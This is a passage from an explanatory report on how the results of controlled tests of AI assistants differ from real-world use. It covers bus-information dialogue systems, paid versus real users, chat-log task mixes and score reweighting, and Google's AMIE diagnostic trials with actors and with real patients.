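A transport authority that chose System 3 based on the controlled test would have given its passengers about 73 fewer correct answers per thousand calls than if it had chosen System 4.

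### Why one system fell so far

Black and colleagues trace much of the reversal to speech recognition. They measured the word error rate, which is roughly the share of a caller's words that the system gets wrong. When researchers called, it was almost the same for System 3 (27.9%) and System 4 (27.5%). When members of the public called, it rose to 42.5% for System 3 but only 35.7% for System 4. For every system, calls with more recognition errors were less likely to succeed.

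The systems also handled calls differently. System 4 always asked for one piece of information at a time. System 3 was less directive and seldom confirmed callers' answers, which made it the fastest of the three. Black and colleagues speculate that step-by-step questions led the public to give answers that the software could recognise. The researchers may have needed less guidance because they worked on such systems themselves, which would explain why this design brought little benefit in the controlled test.

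Rankings could also reverse in typed conversations, even though these involve no speech recognition. An assistant that begins with questions gains nothing by asking them when the first message is complete, as Dana's is, but if a tenant writes "landlord wont give my money back", it could rank above an assistant that answers sooner.

The public's calls also went wrong in different ways. Multiplying out the percentages that Black and colleagues published gives the following picture.

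| Outcome | System 3, researchers | System 3, public | System 4, researchers | System 4, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 89.4% | 64.6% | 74.6% | 71.9% |
| Wrong bus or time | 9.3% | 3.5% | 15.7% | 6.0% |
| Wrongly said it had no bus | 0% | 17.9% | 0% | 11.0% |
| No answer | 1.3% | 14.0% | 9.6% | 11.0% |

In the controlled test, where researchers made the calls, neither system turned a caller away by mistake. When the public called, this became System 3's most common failure. Developers who studied only the researchers' calls would have tried to reduce wrong timetables, which were already the rarest failure with the public.

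### Patience, noise and stakes

The callers, their surroundings, their phones and their reasons for calling all changed between the laboratory and the public line. Because these changed together, neither Pittsburgh comparison can show how much each one mattered, though both contain clues.

Patience is one likely cause. In the Challenge, the public's calls were shorter than the researchers' on all three systems. On System 1, the public's calls averaged 111 seconds and the researchers' averaged 155. The public also used fewer words per turn. Black and colleagues suggest that the researchers may have been more patient, or that the public may have given up when errors mounted.

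Noise is easier to reproduce. Kjeldskov and Skov describe a laboratory study in which researchers played recorded street noise and projected obstacles onto the floor for people to avoid as they walked. In another, participants used a device while walking on a treadmill. Traffic noise doesn't affect typed conversations in the same way, but people on a pavement still have to look up. Evaluators could send participants outside with the deposit task on their phones and count how many miss the warning at the end of a reply.

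The effect of stakes is harder to predict. Having something to lose can make people more careful, as it may have done for the nurses who worried about unsaved data and the bank customers who used their own accounts. It can also make them leave sooner. A caller whose bus is due in five minutes can't spend three of them correcting a machine, but a recruited caller has time to keep trying. Real users therefore won't necessarily try harder than participants, even though they care more.

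### What the payment is for

Some researchers think payment makes people careless. In *Beyond Turing*, Eskenazi, Mehri and colleagues (2019) argue that paid users want to finish the task, while real users want a result they can use. In their example, a person asks for Eritrean food and the system replies that the person wants any kind of food. The paid user says yes, while the real user objects and explains that Eritrean food is like Ethiopian or Somalian. The example doesn't show how often paid users behave this way.

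In Ai's results, by contrast, the paid callers had longer conversations and seemed to try harder than the public. The two views may be compatible. A person in a laboratory, with a researcher nearby, may work patiently through a procedure without caring which bus the system suggests. Someone paid online for each finished task has more reason to accept a wrong answer and move on.

Payment can also make people more active than real users. In *What is wrong with you?* (2022), the paid users of a conversational system for Amazon's Alexa were internal workers whose job was to test and probe it, and they took the initiative much more than the public did. Paying people to attend, to finish or to find faults encourages different behaviour, so a report that says only that participants "received compensation" omits an important detail, which is what they were paid for.

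Evaluators can recruit users without paying them. For *Interactive Evaluation of Dialog Track at DSTC9* (2022), Mehri, Feng and colleagues spent $2,500 on Facebook advertisements inviting people to chat with 11 systems, including two baselines. They collected 4,651 conversations after removing offensive ones, at about 54 cents each. They expected unpaid users to be more invested and to have longer, more meaningful conversations, but they had no paid group for comparison. They left the 1,691 conversations (36%) with fewer than four turns out of the final assessment. This makes sense for judging how well a system sustains a conversation, but it also removes many of the people who lost interest, and a company would want to know about them.

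Unpaid volunteers may still lack a real need for the system. Eskenazi and colleagues define real users as people with a personal need for what the system offers, whether that is a completed task, enjoyment or companionship. Someone who clicks on an advert out of curiosity may meet this definition by seeking enjoyment, but that doesn't make them representative of a tenant who is owed £900.

### Being watched in the field

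Researchers can be present in field studies too. At the Danish hospital, each nurse wore a microphone and carried a device with a small camera clipped to it. One researcher followed with the recording equipment, while another asked questions in the corridor. Demand characteristics can influence participants in these conditions as they do in a laboratory.

Of the field settings described here, the Let's Go public telephone line came closest to ordinary use. It recorded its callers too, but they had called to ask about a bus and had no researcher beside them. The hospital study involved real work and real patients, but people were being observed. If an evaluator asks tenants to share their screens while they seek advice about their own disputes, the problem is real, but being watched may make the tenants unusually polite, thorough or reluctant to reveal that they are behind on the rent.

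### Eight weeks instead of ten minutes

Most tests cover only a person's first use of an assistant. Turunen and colleagues found that calls to their bus service when it was new differed significantly from later calls. This could be because callers learn how to use the service, because people who called out of curiosity stop calling, or both.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, followed people for much longer. They gave 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, a series of practical tasks to do in a working laboratory without guidance from the staff, over 39 four-hour sessions in eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Both groups first had four hours of training in using such models. The researchers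 paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study.

Access to the models made no significant difference to the main outcome, completing a core set of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with models completed the set (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the true success rate with models could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter of the rate without them to 2.6 times that rate. The researchers had planned the study around success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. People with models tended to get further, and their completion rate was higher on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

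Between the second and eighth weeks of the study, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping them, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped. An evaluator who asked users for their opinion in week two would have heard a more favourable one than in week eight, and Dana gives hers after ten minutes.

More experience may not be the whole explanation. The tasks became available at different times, and the models were more useful for some than for others, so by week eight people may have been judging the models on different work. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration throughout, so the people with models probably weren't just tired of the study. To separate the effects of time and task, the researchers would have had to vary the order of the tasks or repeat an early one at the end.

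The study was long and used a working laboratory, but the task was still staged. Hong and colleagues chose the goals, blocked email and messaging, and forbade participants to study the subject outside the sessions. Someone working on their own project could ask a friend or read up at the weekend. The models also date from mid-2025, so the success rates are a poor guide to what people could do with today's models.

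People don't necessarily learn to get more from an assistant by using it for longer. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), an analysis of conversations over time, found that habits tend to persist and that users may not discover more useful tasks by exploring on their own. A single session might therefore be a fair sample of how someone phrases requests but a poor guide to whether they will still trust the answers two months later.

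### Changing one thing at a time

Evaluators could find out which differences matter by moving from the laboratory to the field in steps. For a service like Let's Go, there might be four:

1. Recruited people call from a quiet room about a journey the researchers chose.
2. They make the same calls on their own phones from the street.
3. They call from the street about journeys they are about to make.
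4. Members of the public call without anyone asking them to.

Suppose the completion rates are 81%, 76%, 71% and 66%. Noise and poorer phone connections would then account for the first five-point drop, having a real journey for the second, and the remaining differences between recruited callers and the public for the third. The size of each drop might change if the steps were run in a different order, since noise could do more harm to people in a hurry. Running the steps with two systems would also show where their ranking reverses, if it does.

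Such a study would need more than 1,000 calls at each step to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a five-point drop between neighbouring steps. A running service can easily supply the calls for the last step. The three systems in the Challenge received 1,871 public calls in 42 days. The other steps would require thousands of calls from recruited people, whereas Ai and colleagues had 102. Evaluators who can't afford that many could run just the first and last steps, which would measure the whole gap but not explain it.

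## Using chat logs to check and correct scripted results

Companies that run AI assistants hold chat logs from millions of people using them for their own reasons. They record what each person typed, what the assistant replied and when. An evaluator can compare the logs with a test to see whether real users make the same kinds of request as test participants and word them the same way. Logs also show the task mix, the share of each kind of request. The evaluator can use those shares to recalculate a test score as if participants had made each kind of request as often as real users do. The calculation is easy, but it corrects only part of the difference between a test and everyday use.

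### Public collections

Outside researchers have relied mostly on two collections of chat logs from the early years of chat assistants. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gave people free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to record their conversations anonymously. They collected a million conversations, along with each user's country, state and scrambled internet address.

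The other collection, *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), contains a million conversations with 25 models, collected from a demonstration page for the Vicuna model and from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes them as evaluation sessions in which people probe the models. The visitors had no script, but many had come to test something, so their conversations are a poor guide to how a tenant would use an assistant to get his deposit back.

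Each collection also has its own peculiarities. *WildVis* (2024), a tool for exploring such logs, shows a cluster of requests for Midjourney image-generation prompts in WildChat and a cluster about chemistry in the other collection. A few heavy users can also distort the shares. When cleaning a later, larger release of WildChat, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* removed 3,099 addresses that had produced 677,000 conversations, or about 218 each. It also ended its analysis at September 2024 because later data contained huge spikes of traffic that didn't look like conversation.

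### What the companies publish

The companies' own studies are larger and more recent. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) covers the consumer version of ChatGPT from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025. It found that messages unrelated to work had grown from 53% to more than 70% of the total. OpenAI now updates these figures regularly. Its *Signals individual data* (2026) runs to September 2026 and covers accounts that individuals manage themselves. It leaves out enterprise accounts and the coding tool Codex, so OpenAI warns that it probably understates business and technical use.

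Anthropic publishes a series of reports called the Economic Index. For the March 2026 report, it matched conversations to the occupations that normally do the tasks involved. For the June 2026 report, the newest, it also sorted conversations by what they produced, such as an explanation or a report. The June figures below cover ordinary chat and Cowork, a product for longer tasks.

| Source | Size and period | Whose conversations | Who or what labelled them | Main shares |
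|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 1 million conversations, April 2023 to May 2024 | People who gave their data for free access | Journalists, for a sample of 458 | Creative writing and role-play 21%, homework 18%, search and other inquiries 17%, work 15%, coding 7% |
| Chatterji and colleagues | 1.5 million conversations, up to July 2025 | Consumer ChatGPT users | A language model | Practical guidance 28.3%, writing 28.1%, seeking information 21.3% |
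| Anthropic, March | 1 million Claude.ai conversations, one week in February 2026 | Claude.ai users | Claude | Computer and mathematical tasks 35%. By purpose: personal 42%, coursework 12% |
| Anthropic, June | A continuous sample, spring 2026 | Chat and Cowork users | An automated classifier | Explanations 17%, documents and reports 15%, guidance 11% |

The WildChat shares come from the Washington Post, as Willison (2024) reports, and have margins of error of up to about four percentage points. The 1.5 million figure comes from OpenAI's summary of the ChatGPT study.

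Task shares differ so much between assistants that an evaluator has to choose a source that matches the product being tested. Programming made up only 4.2% of ChatGPT messages in the 2025 study, while over a third of Claude.ai conversations involved computer and mathematical tasks. The two companies define their categories differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But an evaluator who used the ChatGPT shares to test an assistant for programmers would give programming far too little weight.

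OpenAI says in *Download data and methodology* that it now samples messages uniformly, whereas the 2025 study picked one message from each sampled conversation, and that this changes the reported shares. Suppose nine conversations each contain two user messages about recipes, and a tenth contains 18 about a short story. Fiction then accounts for 10% of conversations but 50% of messages. A scripted test usually gives each conversation one score, so its evaluators need shares of conversations, not messages.

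The mix of tasks also changes over time. Between November 2025 and February 2026, personal use of Claude.ai rose from 35% to 42% of conversations and coursework fell from 19% to 12%, partly because some students were on holiday. In the June report, personal use was around 35% on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, tax requests were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A tax assistant tested against May's mix could therefore serve people poorly at its busiest time of year.

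### How a program labels a conversation

In the ChatGPT studies, software removes personal details from each message, and a language model then assigns the message to a category from a fixed list, using up to ten earlier messages for context. No researcher reads the messages. OpenAI's guide to the data includes the model's instructions. The instructions for deciding whether a message concerns work include two sample messages, "rewrite this HR complaint" for work and "does ice reduce pimples?" for everything else.

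With Anthropic's tool, a researcher asks an open question, such as what type of guidance each person wanted, and Claude answers it for every conversation. The tool groups the answers, and the researcher sees only the categories and their percentages.

Such labels are hard to check because nobody is allowed to read the private conversations, so OpenAI compared its labels with human judgements on WildChat conversations instead. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a blog post about the study, points out that the check used only 149 conversations and that the human judges often disagreed with each other. Their agreement on topic was 0.46, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

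Anthropic's experience suggests that questions that work on public chat logs may not work on private ones. In August 2026, Anthropic described a pilot in which three outside research groups studied its logs. The groups tried out their questions on WildChat, a public dataset, where they could read the conversations and check the answers. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories when applied to Claude's users, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use.

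### Comparing the mix with published tests

The table compares the ChatGPT shares from the 2025 study with NIST's three pilot scenarios and Naveed and Fain's two email tasks, all described earlier. OpenAI lists recipes under seeking information. Placing the television scenario there too, and the trip scenario under practical guidance, is a matter of judgement.

| Kind of request | NIST's pilot | Naveed and Fain's email tasks | ChatGPT messages |
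|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking information | 2 of 3 scenarios | None | 21.3% |
| Practical guidance | 1 of 3 | None | 28.3% |
| Writing | None | 2 of 2 | 28.1% |
| Everything else | None | None | 22.3% |

NIST chose its three scenarios to represent particular risks, so it was reasonable to leave out writing tasks. But an average over those scenarios would not describe everyday use of a general assistant.

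The email tasks cover only part of a common kind of request, writing help, because participants could ask only for feedback on their own drafts. Editing or criticising text that the user supplies made up 10.6% of ChatGPT messages, and well over half of the writing requests were of other kinds. Evaluators should compare narrow categories as well as broad ones, because broad categories can match even when the requests within them differ.

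### How real conversations begin and end

Many logged conversations are short. The English part of LMSYS-Chat-1M averages 1.9 user messages per conversation (1,498,473 messages in 777,453 conversations), and WildChat averages about 2.5 turns. But length depends heavily on the task. In Anthropic's June report, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 exchanges. A test that allows three exchanges would be enough for many questions but would cut off most people writing an article.

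Real users' opening messages can be vague. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) notes that WildChat includes ambiguous requests and messages that switch between languages. Researchers often remove the least clear ones. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) excluded WildChat conversations that were too ambiguous to categorise, along with adversarial and explicit ones, before drawing a sample of 100,000. This makes the rest easier to label but also removes some of the openings that an assistant is most likely to misunderstand. Evaluators who want to know how often real users are vague should count ambiguous messages before discarding them.

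Evaluators can use chat logs for a simple check of how realistic a scenario is. In the deposit study, they could mix 50 opening messages from participants like Dana with 50 from real tenants, and ask readers to guess which are which. If a reader gets about 50 of the 100 right, the two groups are hard to tell apart. If a reader gets 90 right, the evaluators can ask how the reader recognized the participants' messages. The participants might have written in complete sentences, or mentioned the sum, the stain and the photo all in the first line.

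The end of a conversation is harder to interpret. A tenant who gets a good answer and one who gives up may both leave after one reply, so their logs look the same. A long conversation isn't necessarily a bad sign either. The Stanford group in Anthropic's pilot found that friction was common but often productive, because it pushed people to clarify what they wanted. To estimate how many people leave in frustration, a company would have to survey a random sample of users soon after their conversations end.

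### Correcting a score for the task mix

Suppose the tenancy evaluators split their test equally between two kinds of request. Some participants ask what a rule means, such as how long a landlord has to return a deposit, and others want help with a live dispute. In the logs, however, 80% of real requests are about disputes. The score is the share of people who come away with the right answer, and a later field study measures how real users do.

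| | Rules | Disputes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the test (q) | 50% | 50% | |
| Share of real use (p) | 20% | 80% | |
| Test score (s) | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Test score, reweighted to real use | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Field score (t) | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.53 |

Reweighting means averaging the test scores with the field shares, 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.66. The true field average is lower still, because real users do worse than participants on both kinds of request. The whole difference splits into two sums over the kinds of request:

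field average − test average = sum of (p − q)s + sum of p(t − s)

The first sum is the effect of the task mix:

(0.2 − 0.5) × 0.90 + (0.8 − 0.5) × 0.60 = −0.09

The second is the effect of everything that changes within a kind of request, such as what people type and whether they read the reply:

0.2 × (0.85 − 0.90) + 0.8 × (0.45 − 0.60) = −0.13

Of the total drop of 0.22, the mix accounts for 0.09 and changed behaviour for 0.13. Reweighting corrects only for the mix, so an evaluator who reported 0.66 as the expected result in everyday use would still overestimate it by 0.13.

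The split between mix and behaviour depends partly on which scores the evaluators use to calculate the effect of the change in mix. If they use the field scores instead of the test scores, the change in mix accounts for 0.12 and behaviour for 0.10. The test scores are the better choice before a field study, when the evaluators don't yet have field scores.

Reweighting also makes a score less precise, because the score then depends more on one part of the test. With 150 participants on each kind of request, the standard error rises from 2.3 points to 3.2. Evaluators who have the field shares in advance can avoid much of this loss of precision by assigning more participants to disputes.

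Labeling errors matter less in this example. If the classifier mislabeled 10% of each kind of question, the apparent share of rules questions would be 26% instead of 20%, and the reweighted score would be 0.68 instead of 0.66. The evaluators would gain more from learning how real users behave than from perfecting the classifier.

### When reweighting would be enough

Reweighting gives the right answer if real users score the same as participants on every kind of request (t = s). It could also give the right answer by chance, if real users did better on some kinds and worse on others and the differences cancelled out. The test must also cover every kind of request that matters, because reweighting can't fill in a missing score. NIST's three scenarios can't be reweighted to represent ChatGPT's users because they include no score for writing.

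The evaluators could test the assumption directly by grading real conversations. They would ask a random sample of tenants for permission to use their conversations, collect the facts of each case, and have the housing lawyer judge what the tenants came away believing. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 0.60 to 0.45 on disputes, they would need about 170 test conversations and 170 real ones. Detecting the smaller drop on rules, from 0.90 to 0.85, would take about 680 of each.

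Two results from Anthropic's logs suggest that the assumption often fails. Both compare groups of real users rather than scripted scenarios with real use, but the arithmetic is similar. In the June report, Anthropic rated how much users left Claude to decide for itself, on a scale from 1 to 5. Sessions in its coding tool, Claude Code, scored 0.37 points higher than chat and Cowork conversations. About a third of this difference arose because users asked for a different mix of outputs. The rest arose because Claude Code users delegated more even when they asked for the same kind of output. For blog posts and articles, the median Claude Code session had one human prompt, compared with 13 rounds in chat and Cowork. Reweighting the chat and Cowork conversations to match Claude Code's mix of outputs would therefore have corrected only about a third of the difference.

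The March report compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-term users were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation. The gap shrank to about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrow tasks, and was about 4 with further controls, including the model and the country. Differences in tasks therefore explain only part of the gap. A test with mostly new users could give the wrong score for an assistant's regular users, even if its mix of tasks matched theirs exactly. However, Claude itself judged whether the conversations succeeded, and experienced users' conversations might simply be easier for it to judge.

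Finer categories can help. If "disputes" covers both stained carpets and bankrupt landlords, and real tenants ask about bankrupt landlords more often, the lower field score may come from harder problems instead of different behaviour. Splitting the category would move some of the difference from the second sum to the first. But the evaluators would need participants for each new category, and finer categories would not account for differences in behaviour, such as tenants who stop reading halfway through a reply.

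### What logs leave out

Logs don't record what people wanted or what happened afterwards. If a tenant asks for a letter to his landlord, the log contains the letter but not whether he sent it or got his £900 back. Anthropic has started to fill part of this gap by matching about 9,700 people's survey answers to samples of their sessions, to compare what people say about AI with how they use it. But it left out anyone with fewer than five sessions, which would exclude people who tried the assistant once and disliked it. Only 12% of the matched respondents were women.

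The logs also omit many people. WildChat covers people who found a free chatbot on Hugging Face, a website popular with AI developers, and agreed to share their conversations. OpenAI leaves out under-18s, people who opted out of having their messages used for training, deleted conversations and banned accounts. People may be especially likely to delete conversations about an embarrassing symptom or a debt. Counting messages also gives more weight to the people who use the assistant most. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that users send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start.

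To protect privacy, OpenAI adds random noise to its published counts, so that nobody can work out from them whether a particular message was included. This makes the counts somewhat less accurate. The noise hardly affects a worldwide share, but figures for one topic in one US state are less reliable because they come from far fewer messages.

Logs also omit needs that people never bring to the assistant. Suppose 100 tenants have questions, 20 about rules and 80 about disputes. Half of those with disputes have heard that the assistant handles them badly, so they go elsewhere. The logs then show 20 questions about rules and 40 about disputes. Weighting the scripted results by these shares gives a score of 0.70, while weighting them by all 100 tenants' questions gives 0.66. The score is higher because the tenants who avoided the assistant are missing from the logs.

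The task mix also changes when an assistant gains new abilities. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that the share of messages about images and other media rose to 7.8% after the company released a new image generator in April 2026. Some of those users may have wanted images for years. Use and need can also differ within a single profession. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (November 2026) describes a study of 207,049 sessions in which data analysis was the largest use, at 33.7%. But scientists in a survey ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data higher among the activities that matter to their results. A test built only from the logs would concentrate on data analysis and could miss what scientists most want help with.

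Few users leave ratings, and those who do may be unusual, so ratings don't solve the problem of missing outcomes. Suppose 80% of 100,000 conversations satisfy the user, 1% of satisfied users click a thumbs-up and 4% of dissatisfied users click a thumbs-down. The company receives 800 of each, so the assistant appears to satisfy only half of its users. Satisfaction is also hard to judge from the text. When people rated the quality of interactions for the 2025 ChatGPT study, their agreement was 0.13, barely better than chance.

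### Replaying logged openings

A company developing a new model has no logs of people using it, but it can send the model opening messages from old logs and grade the replies. People wrote these messages in their own words to meet real needs, which avoids priming, and the mix of tasks roughly matches real use, so the company doesn't have to invent one. The model also finds it harder to recognise the evaluation as a test.

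Replaying logged messages to a new model works for the opening message because the user wrote it before seeing any reply. The user's later messages depend on what the old model said. Suppose a tenant wrote "landlord wont give my money back", the old model asked which country he lived in, and he answered "england". If the new model asks whether he has photos of the flat, "england" doesn't answer the question. The new model may then apologise for the confusion or guess at what he meant, and the graders would be judging how it handles an exchange that no real person would have.

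Replay works best for the first user message in a chat, which limits how much of a log evaluators can use. First messages make up 52% of user messages in the English part of LMSYS-Chat-1M and about 40% in WildChat, but in the typical Claude chat that produces a blog post, the first message is only one of 13 user messages. Replay is therefore least informative for long collaborative tasks, where an assistant's ability to recover from a misunderstanding matters most.

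To test later turns in a conversation, evaluators can keep the old model's replies and grade only the new model's next one, a method that de Vries and colleagues criticise. If the old model didn't ask about photos, this shows whether the new one addresses the omission, but not whether it would have asked in the first place. Alternatively, a person or a user simulator can take over from the tenant after the first reply, although they may not respond as the original tenant would have.

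Openings taken from chat logs can also go out of date. People who used ChatGPT in 2023 chose requests and wording to suit what it could do then, and many of today's users would attach a tenancy agreement instead of describing it. A company that runs an assistant can reduce this problem by drawing new openings from its logs every month, but outside researchers who rely on WildChat are testing new models on requests written for old ones.

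## Health and personal advice: from acted cases to real needs

A chat log can show that an assistant told someone with chest pain to rest, but usually not whether the person was ill. That missing information matters most in health, where a bad answer can injure someone before any evaluator reads it. Medical researchers have therefore tended to test assistants with actors first, and only later with patients, under supervision. Google's research system AMIE has been tested with both, so its results show some of what changes when patients replace actors.

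### An exam with an acted patient

Medical schools were grading conversations long before chatbots existed. Many use the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE). As *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) describes it, candidates move through a series of timed stations, usually meeting an actor with a particular medical problem at each one, and do a set task such as taking a medical history or explaining a test result. The actor is a standardized patient, trained to present the same case in the same way to every candidate so that examiners can compare candidates fairly.

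According to *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025), examiners use a checklist written for the case and also judge the performance as a whole, because there is no single correct conversation. In a British sample case about a patient coughing up blood, for example, the examiner's notes list suitable investigations, starting with a chest X-ray.

Standardized patients are much better prepared than the members of the public in Bean's trial, who had only a short written case. But they are easier to interview than many real patients, because they know their story, aren't frightened and stay until the end.

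### How Google tested AMIE

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) interviews patients and suggests diagnoses. The preprint, *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), reported a test with 149 cases. The *Nature* version, *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025), has 159. Two exam laboratories attached to medical schools in Canada and India prepared most of the 159, and 14 came from a British exam's published samples. Each case had a true diagnosis and a list of acceptable alternatives.

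The 20 people who played the patients were medical students, trainee doctors and nurse practitioners with experience of such exams. They were experts acting as laypeople, with enough medical training to know why a doctor asks whether a pain spreads to the arm. For each case, the actor had two text chats, one with AMIE and one with a primary care doctor, in random order and without knowing which was which. The researchers told the actors to play the role in the case and finish within 20 minutes. AMIE and the 20 doctors had instructions not to reveal whether they were human.

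Afterwards, AMIE and the doctors each listed three to ten possible diagnoses and proposed a plan. The actors rated the conversations, and three specialists with the answer key graded each case. AMIE did better than the doctors on 30 of the specialists' 32 measures and 25 of the actors' 26. Its first-choice diagnosis was right significantly more often than the doctors'.

Tu and colleagues then had AMIE diagnose the cases from the doctors' conversations. According to an automated grader, it did about as well as it had with its own conversations, and better than the doctors had. Evidently the doctors had asked good enough questions, and AMIE was better at interpreting the answers. But actors who know their case and answer clearly are easy to interview, so this test could hide a weakness in interviewing. In separate conversations with simulated patients, AMIE's diagnoses were worse when the patient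 had poor English.

The mix of cases was unrealistic too. At most 13 of the 159 cases (8%) had no new disease to find, whereas Tu and colleagues note that most assessment in primary care consists of ruling disease out. Suppose a system correctly assesses 90% of patients who have a disease and 60% of those who don't. It would score 88% on the exam but only 72% in a clinic where six in ten patients have no disease.

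### Doctors at a keyboard

The text chat put the doctors at a disadvantage, because Google had designed AMIE for text, while doctors are more used to diagnosing people by phone or video. These doctors had only two practice sessions. AMIE also wrote much longer replies, which may have made it seem more attentive. Tu and colleagues say their study should not be taken as representative of usual practice.

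A later test replaced text chat, which was unfamiliar to the doctors, with video. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared a newer version of AMIE with ten doctors, using 15 professional actors and 100 cases. AMIE's first-choice diagnosis was right in 91% of cases and the doctors' in 77%. On checklists written for each case, AMIE earned 83% of the points and the doctors 68%. Unfamiliarity with text chat therefore can't explain AMIE's whole lead in acted consultations.

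In the video test, the doctors had to turn their cameras off because AMIE has no face. AMIE was much better than the doctors at guiding patients through a physical examination (72% against 39%), but doctors normally do these examinations in person. Nagda and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to find out how useful remote examinations are, given the time and effort they take. Checklist scoring gives credit for each listed step, even one that a busy doctor might reasonably skip.

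Relying on actors also limits which cases evaluators can use. Nagda and colleagues left out skin conditions because actors can't fake a convincing rash, and they had trouble recruiting older actors for diseases that mostly affect older people. The time between visits is hard to simulate too. In *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, a test of follow-up care, actors returned for three visits about two days apart. A real patient with new blood pressure tablets might have gone six weeks between visits and forgotten to take them.

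Tu's actors didn't know whether they were talking to a machine. This made the comparison fair, but it also removed something that matters in real use, because people who open a chatbot know it is a machine. Nagda and colleagues cite research in which patients who believed they were writing to a chatbot described their symptoms less well than those who believed they were writing to a doctor.

### A hundred patients in Boston

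Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center then tried AMIE with patients at a large primary care practice. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 adults who chatted with it in the five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE took a history and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor, who received the transcript and a summary.

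A second doctor watched every chat through a shared screen, ready to stop it if the patient was at risk of harm, became very distressed or asked to stop. This doctor then talked to the patient and corrected any mistakes. Eight weeks later, three doctors who had not seen AMIE's suggestions worked out each patient's final diagnosis from their records.

| | Tu and colleagues | Nagda and colleagues | Brodeur and colleagues |
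|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 159 acted cases | 100 acted cases | 98 real patients in the analysis |
| Left out | Children, psychiatry, inpatients | Children, inpatients, skin conditions | Emergencies, pregnancy, mental health, people without a computer |
| What the doctors had | Text chat | Video, with their own cameras off | The appointment, the patient's records and AMIE's transcript |
| Protection for patients | Not needed | Not needed | A doctor watching live |
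| AMIE's first diagnosis correct | More often than the doctors' | 91% | 56% |
| AMIE compared with doctors | Better on 30 of 32 specialist measures | 83% of checklist points against 68% | Similar diagnoses, but less practical and less cost-effective plans |

The two studies used different models and different kinds of answer key, so the move from actors to patients may not fully explain the fall from 91% to 56%. An acted case has one true diagnosis because its author chose one. If a real patient's cough clears up by itself, the best available answer is the diagnosis the doctor wrote down. For 52 of the 98 patients, no test confirmed the final diagnosis. The clinic had also sent AMIE's suggestions to the doctors, which may have influenced their diagnoses and made AMIE look more accurate than it was.

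AMIE's lead over doctors disappeared in Boston, but the comparison there favoured the doctors, who could examine patients, look up their records and read what AMIE had already found out. The clinic would use such a system this way, so the result is informative about its use there. It doesn't show that AMIE is worse at interviewing real patients than at interviewing actors.

The supervising doctors did not have to stop any of the 100 chats, but the true rate of such stops among similar patients could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. They stepped in three times without stopping the conversation, once to ask about symptoms and rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation was in the future. Three in 100 is compatible with a true rate from 0.6% to 8.5%. Without supervision, these patients would have had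 to notice the problems themselves or wait for their appointment.

The participants were also a selected group. The clinic had 1,452 urgent care visits during the study, and 140 eligible patients agreed to take part by phone. People over 60 made more than half of the visits, but 51% of the participants were under 50. Halfway through, AMIE had become slow, so the researchers switched to a faster and slightly weaker model, whereas in a study with acted patients they could have waited until the problem was fixed.

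### What patients did that actors don't

Two of the patients who started a chat had to leave the study because they wanted to discuss something other than the recorded reason for their appointment. One conversation was about pregnancy and the other about mental health, both of which the researchers had excluded. In an acted case, the recorded reason is nearly always what the patient wants to discuss.

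Patients also gave AMIE lower ratings than actors had in earlier studies, especially for trust. Fewer than half thought it would keep their information confidential or that it was honest and trustworthy. Actors have no reason to worry about confidentiality, since the medical history they type in isn't theirs. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that the lower ratings may reflect a basic limitation of acted tests.

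Many patients write much less than actors do. *Directional AI Advice* (2026), a healthcare experiment, includes an analysis of 1,192 messages that patients sent to a chatbot during 956 visits, so at least 720 of those visits (75%) had only one patient message. In Tu's study, AMIE and the doctors could gather enough information for an accurate list of diagnoses within the first ten turns, but skilful questioning does little good if the patient leaves after the first reply.

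Some of those patients wanted something other than a diagnosis. In an example from *Directional AI Advice*, a patient asked whether they would have to give their real name to get tested at the CDC, a public health agency. People also tell chatbots things they might hesitate to bring up in person. *How Are Patients Using Healthcare Chatbots?* (Hastings, 2025) describes a University of Colorado study of a chatbot that patients used mainly for tasks such as booking appointments. Patients sometimes turned to it first with sensitive problems, from mental health to bills. A test of whether such a chatbot books appointments correctly would not cover these conversations.

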